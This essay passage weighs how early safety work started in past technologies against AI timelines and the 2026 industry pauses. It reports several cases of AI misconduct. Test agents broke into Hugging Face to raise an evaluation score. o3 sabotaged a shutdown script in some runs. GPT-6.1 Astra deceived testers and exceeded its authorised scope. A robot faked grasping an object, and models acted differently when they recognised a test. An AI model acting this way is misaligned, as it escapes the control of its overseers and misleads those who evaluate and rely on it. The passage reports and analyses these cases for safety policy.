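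Some of the classifications are also doubtful. The study counts monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, though the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as safe. It leaves out the MMR scare because no regulator acted, even though vaccination fell in Britain. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of regulation, but false alarms like this one matter when judging whether to believe a warning. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their full list so that others could try. Their evidence is good enough to reject the argument that false alarms must be common because critics can name dozens of them.

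### What the cases can support

Hardly anyone hears about a danger that an engineer removed at the design stage, because there was no accident to report. Success can even make a warning look foolish, as it did when programmers fixed the year 2000 bug in time and many people decided it had never been serious. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 early efforts succeed and 60 fail, and that historians notice a tenth of the successes and half of the failures. They would know of four successes and 30 failures, and would estimate the success rate at 12 per cent when it was really 40 per cent.

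The bias can also run the other way, because people forget most failed attempts to prepare for technologies that never arrived, and scientists who were right early, like Szilard, attract biographers. Molecular nanotechnology is an exception only because grey goo became famous. It is hard to say which of these selection effects is larger, so the known cases can't give even a rough success rate.

There are also very few of them. Ord (2022) warns that the development of a major technology involves so much chance that it might not turn out the same way twice, and he treats the bomb as a source of hints rather than a map. Six cases do not help as much as one might hope. Suppose that three of them count as successes, and that those three are exactly the ones with good feedback. There are 20 ways to pick three cases from six, so a match this neat has a one in 20 chance of arising by luck. But someone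 who tries six unrelated explanations, each present in three of the cases, has a much better chance of finding at least one such match:

1 − (19/20)⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. The cases are not independent either. The Foresight drafters took Asilomar as a model, and biologists debated mirror life at the same conference centre fifty years later.

It is also unclear what most of the efforts changed. MIRI admits that Szilard's secrecy may have made little difference, and the same may be true of the Asilomar rules and the halt on mirror life. Post-quantum cryptography is the clearest exception, because nobody would have designed and tested a replacement for RSA without setting out to.

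With those limits in mind, early work seems to have been most reliable where it made a precise claim that other people could check. Shor's proof showed cryptographers which codes would fail, and Manabe and Wetherald predicted that the stratosphere would cool. Nobody could check most of the Foresight rules. The ignition calculation is a partial exception. Nobody could fully check it before the test, but it had large safety margins.

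Whether anyone used the work depended more on how many people had to cooperate and how much they had to give up. A few journal editors could hide American fission research, and a few browser makers could protect much of the internet's traffic. Good climate forecasts had far less effect because nearly every country would have had to change how it produced energy. The American rule on mirror life came soon after the main warning because it required almost no sacrifice.

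## What the record implies for AI

People warned about AI earlier than about most of the technologies compared so far. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained in *Science* how machines could do harm without malice. A machine pursues the purpose its makers give it, which may not be the one they want, and it may act too fast for them to step in. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason the danger might come suddenly. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

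Wiener's article is probably the best candidate for the first sound statement of the hazard. Turing predicted an outcome but said little about how it would happen, whereas Wiener described a mechanism and could point to a program that had already learned to beat its author at draughts.

Arrival would be the first working example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The people building such systems disagree about whether it exists yet. OpenAI welcomed people to "the AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but suggested that future observers might date its arrival to Astra. Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and thinks AGI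 has become a marketing term. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). Four months earlier, in June, he had said three to five years, according to the Chinese news site The Paper. Together, these views put arrival between 2026 and 2029.

| Starting point | Year | Years to 2026 | Years to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's talk | 1951 | 75 | 78 |
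| Wiener's article | 1960 | 66 | 69 |
| Good's intelligence explosion | 1965 | 61 | 64 |
| First organisation later devoted to AI safety | 2000 | 26 | 29 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | 10 | 13 |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | 9 | 12 |

Counting from 2000 makes the research lead time look longer than it was. The organisation founded that year, later renamed MIRI, at first hoped to build advanced AI itself and turned to safety a few years later. For more than a decade, very few people worked on safety full-time. Counting from 2016, by which time the large laboratories had begun doing safety research, gives a lead time of ten to thirteen years.

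Governments took even longer. The first binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models were arguably those in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, 64 years after Wiener's article. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises governments to base such rules on prediction and modelling as well as on observed harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that political institutions cannot keep up with the technology. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

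### Which early work people used

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described five ways a machine-learning system could cause accidents. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. The paper's main example was a cleaning robot, which might switch off its own cameras if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. This fault is known as reward hacking. Ten years later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing showed the same fault in a far more elaborate way. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

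The 2016 paper also discussed systems that do damage nobody thought to forbid, and systems whose work people cannot check often enough. OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for closely related faults. The tests measured whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks and reported its actions properly, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

Learning from human preferences went further, from a paper to a standard part of the product. Programmers cannot write a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two attempts is better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked them to choose. A second network, the reward model, learned to score the clips so that

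chance that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If clip A scores two points more than clip B, the model predicts that a person will choose A 88 per cent of the time. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores while people kept comparing new clips. It could do a backflip after about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

OpenAI applied the method to language models and launched ChatGPT with it in November 2022. Adoption therefore took about five years, much less than for quantum-resistant codes in equipment that is slow to change. Companies had a commercial reason to adopt the method quickly, because it made their models far more useful. In early 2022 people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

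That success complicates the method's record as safety research. A chatbot that follows instructions is safer than one that ignores them, but it is also easier to sell, and ChatGPT's popularity brought a lot of money into AI. Like Szilard's reactor lattice, the method probably hastened the technology its inventors were worried about. Someone would presumably have developed it anyway for commercial reasons, so its safety benefits may have arrived only a few years earlier, at most, than they otherwise would have.

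Most of the more abstract work has had no such use. In the 2010s MIRI studied how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and how it could trust a more intelligent successor. Companies then built AI by training large networks on text, and engineers have found little use for MIRI's mathematics in these systems. MIRI reported in 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed. In 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a book calling for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development.

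Some early ideas survived as testable predictions. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the goal afterwards. In 2025 Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, possibly because its training had rewarded finishing tasks more than following instructions. Omohundro's argument was probably still useful seventeen years later because it didn't depend on how the system was built.

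### The sceptics' case and Russell's reply

Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks would not be surprised that so much of the early work went unused. Their best argument, which lay behind Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, was that researchers had nothing to work on. This argument did not depend entirely on how far away AGI was. Researchers have to guess which problems a machine will have until there is a design, and they cannot test those guesses until the machine exists. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology suffered from both problems, and so did much of MIRI's mathematics. Even when early work needs little money, the few people who care about a danger may spend years on the wrong version of it.

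Stuart Russell answered the sceptics with the example of Rutherford and Szilard, arguing that experts who say AGI is centuries away could be proved wrong as quickly as Rutherford was. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he also asks whether people would call it too soon to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years. He changes Ng's comparison to one in which people are already planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what it will breathe.

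Russell was right about the forecasts. Twelve years after Brooks spoke of centuries, the heads of leading laboratories say AGI is years away or already here. But one famous mistake does not show that experts are usually wrong about distant technologies. Those who doubted molecular assemblers have been right for forty years. Researchers also can't learn from the story what to work on. Szilard's insight gave him very little head start on the physics when fission was discovered, and the asteroid comparison assumes a danger whose path astronomers can calculate.

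Some of Russell's own research is a better answer. In 2016 he and his colleagues described a robot that does not know how much its owner will value an action. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the owner, and that the owner knows which:

| Robot's choice | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and let the owner switch it off | (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5 |

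A robot that is unsure what its owner wants does best by leaving the off switch to the owner, because it can learn from the owner's decision. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. Anyone can check this reasoning without building the robot, so researchers could work on the problem before such robots existed. But companies do not build their current models this way, so it is still unclear whether the result will be useful in practice.

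### Why safety work cannot wait until the end

Ord uses the record of atomic spying to argue against leaving safety work until late, as someone who agrees with the sceptics might hope to do. Under that plan, a company would make its AI more powerful first and deal with control just before it reached AGI. A summary of the 1941 British report that sped up the American project reached Moscow within about two months, and news of plutonium took about two years. Ord concludes that even a company as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years, and that its rivals would then be so close behind that it would have almost no time left for safety.

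He admits that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, with the help of communist sympathisers in Britain and America, and that such conditions may not recur. Ideas were also not enough to build a bomb. The Soviet Union still needed uranium and factories, so its first test came in 1949, four years after the American one. An AI company's rivals similarly need huge numbers of computer chips. But a finished model is a file, and a thief who copies it gets the result of the training without repeating it.

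In late 2026, Ord's argument hardly depends on espionage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that left safety to the end would therefore usually have at most a year to work on it before its rivals caught up. By comparison, the preference method took about five years to come into general use, even though companies wanted it.

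This is a strong argument for doing safety research alongside the rest of AI research. It is much less useful for judging whether people should have begun in 1965 or 2000, when powerful systems did not yet exist.

### When the work had to start

Mosca's inequality gives a way to compare start dates. Applied to AI, it implies that work has started too late if *y*, the years that research and adoption take, is greater than *z*, the years until dangerous systems arrive. The original inequality also adds *x*, the number of years that data must stay secret, to *y*. This term has no counterpart for AI because a future system cannot do harm before it exists.

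Nobody knows *y* for AGI, but the earlier cases suggest a range. The preference method took six years, counted from *Concrete Problems* in 2016 to general use in 2022. For quantum-resistant codes, *y* is 24 years if American agencies meet their 2030 deadline, or 38 by the NSA's slower estimate.

| Safety measure takes as long as | *y* | Latest start if AGI is 10 years away | 30 years away | 100 years away |
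|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preference method | 6 years | In 4 years | In 24 years | In 94 years |
| New codes, fast adoption | 24 years | 14 years ago | In 6 years | In 76 years |
| New codes, slow adoption | 38 years | 28 years ago | 8 years ago | In 62 years |

A long timeline can therefore justify waiting. If AGI is certain to be a century away, even the slowest of these measures can wait for sixty years, and by then researchers will have better tools and a clearer idea of what AGI will be like. If it is thirty years away, waiting is safe only if researchers know that the measure will be fairly quick to develop. MIRI's reply to Brooks, that safe AI might take 250 years to develop, is logically correct, but the other fields include no example of a defence that took nearly that long.

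On the same figures, the decades of neglect after Good's warning mattered less than one might expect. If the technology arrives between 2026 and 2029, a measure that takes 24 years had to start between 2002 and 2005. Doing nothing in the 1970s was therefore harmless, although nobody could have known it then. By 2014, when Brooks wrote, the 12 to 15 years left were enough for something like the preference method, but not for anything as slow as new codes.

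The mistake in 2014 was to plan around the most likely date. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher then saw a 90% chance that AGI was 100 years away and a 10% chance that it was 15. The average is 91.5 years, so the researcher might wait 67 years before starting a measure that takes 24. That plan has a 10% chance of leaving the world with no defence at all. The relevant *z* is the earliest arrival that people cannot confidently rule out.

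The table also counts a year of early work as equal to a year of later work, which Ng and Brooks would deny. Suppose a problem takes six years to solve with real systems to test, and a year of work without them is worth a tenth as much. Thirty early years would then save three of the six. Three years is a small gain from thirty years of work, but it is several times longer than any company's lead over its rivals. If early work is worth nothing, as the sceptics claim, the thirty years save no time.

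AI might shorten *y*, since companies plan to use their models to speed up safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls these plans nebulous and does not think the companies are just a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Even with faster research, adoption would take about as long wherever governments or slow-moving industries had to act.

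### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Both sides draw many of their arguments from the atomic bomb, so it matters how closely AI resembles it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and lists several large differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has only one use. Private companies lead AI development, progress is very fast, and software is harder to detect and control than uranium. No event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger of AI.

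Hatz still finds the comparison useful because much of its value, such as what can be learned from failures, does not depend on close similarity. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works she reviews concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A treaty that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably meet the same objection. Other researchers apply the logic of controlling uranium to advanced computer chips, though chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive.

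In deciding when to begin safety work, the most important difference between the atomic bomb and AI may be how much people can predict. Physicists roughly estimated the bomb's critical mass and power with pen and paper. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) that nobody can do the same for the abilities of future AI systems. He also argues that safety and capability aren't always opposed, since a more capable self-driving car is usually safer. These differences leave less room for calculations like those Bethe and Konopinski did before the Trinity test, and more for safety work that also improves the product.

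The companies that build AI also do much of the research on its safety. They know their own systems well and can put a safety measure into the next model they release, so adoption can be very fast. But they also decide how much risk to take while competing with one another. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming about as well as anyone, but their forecasts did not change what the company told the public. Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers did not have this problem, because the people building those computers did not have to approve the new codes.

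Current models give safety researchers feedback that Szilard and Drexler never had. Researchers can train a model, look for bad behaviour and try again within weeks. But a measure that works on today's models may not work on much stronger ones.

The preference method is the best evidence that safety research on early AI systems might carry over to later ones. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and video games, and it still worked on language models vastly larger than anything in the 2017 experiments. But those experiments also revealed a weakness. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People gave it high scores because they couldn't see the difference. Judges will face this problem more often as AI produces work they can't check.

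Stronger models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that training o3 not to break rules covertly reduced covert actions from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. Feedback on AI is less trustworthy than feedback on codes, because a code works the same way whether or not a cryptographer is attacking it, but it is still far better than none.

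Fermi also approached his first reactor in small steps, but he could use theory to calculate how close he was to the critical point. AI companies have no comparable way to measure how close a model is to being beyond their control. Feedback from today's models is most useful if the next ones differ only a little, and an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would increase the differences between models at the time when keeping them small mattered most.

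### The delays of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to slow down for short periods. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios.

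That September, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for safety reasons. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model went beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them. It had also done worse than its predecessor in the tests of authorised scope and reporting, so a newer model is not always safer. This is a good example of feedback leading a company to drop a model before it harmed the public. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

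That month Paul Christiano, who had worked on both *Concrete Problems* and the preference method, said that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and security were much better, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

On 30 November Amodei announced a much smaller step in an essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more powerful to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining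 to January*. The essay was the sequel to one from September that called for a slowdown, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Lifland reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the January run can presumably start with better methods than a November run would have had.

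Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. He compared the wait to a reactor's control rod. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of each if companies kept to it throughout:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
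|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. In his September essay, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, companies would have to hold back each new model for about 174 days to gain one year.

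Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland believes a slowdown of many years is necessary, and that it probably requires an international agreement because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. The time that safety work took in other fields favours Lifland's view. The quickest safety measure considered here took six years. A few months would be enough for AI only if the remaining problems were much easier than the one that measure addressed, or if AI did most of the research.

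Two or three days probably understates what Anthropic's delay achieved. If the company makes its weights harder to steal in those six weeks, it will have reduced the leak that Ord worried about, even if AGI arrives on the same date. The staff who changed teams will also keep working on safety after January. But these benefits depend on how the company uses the time, which outsiders can't easily check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

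A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its rivals. A six-week delay gives up nearly half of a three-month lead. Biologists could accept the 1974 moratorium more easily because it applied to their competitors too. Barak doubts that pauses make much difference in the long run, and warns that they may let several countries or companies reach the same capabilities at about the same time. That risk is serious if one company pauses while the others catch up. A pause that covered all of them would not remove the risk, but it would at least give their safety researchers the same extra time.
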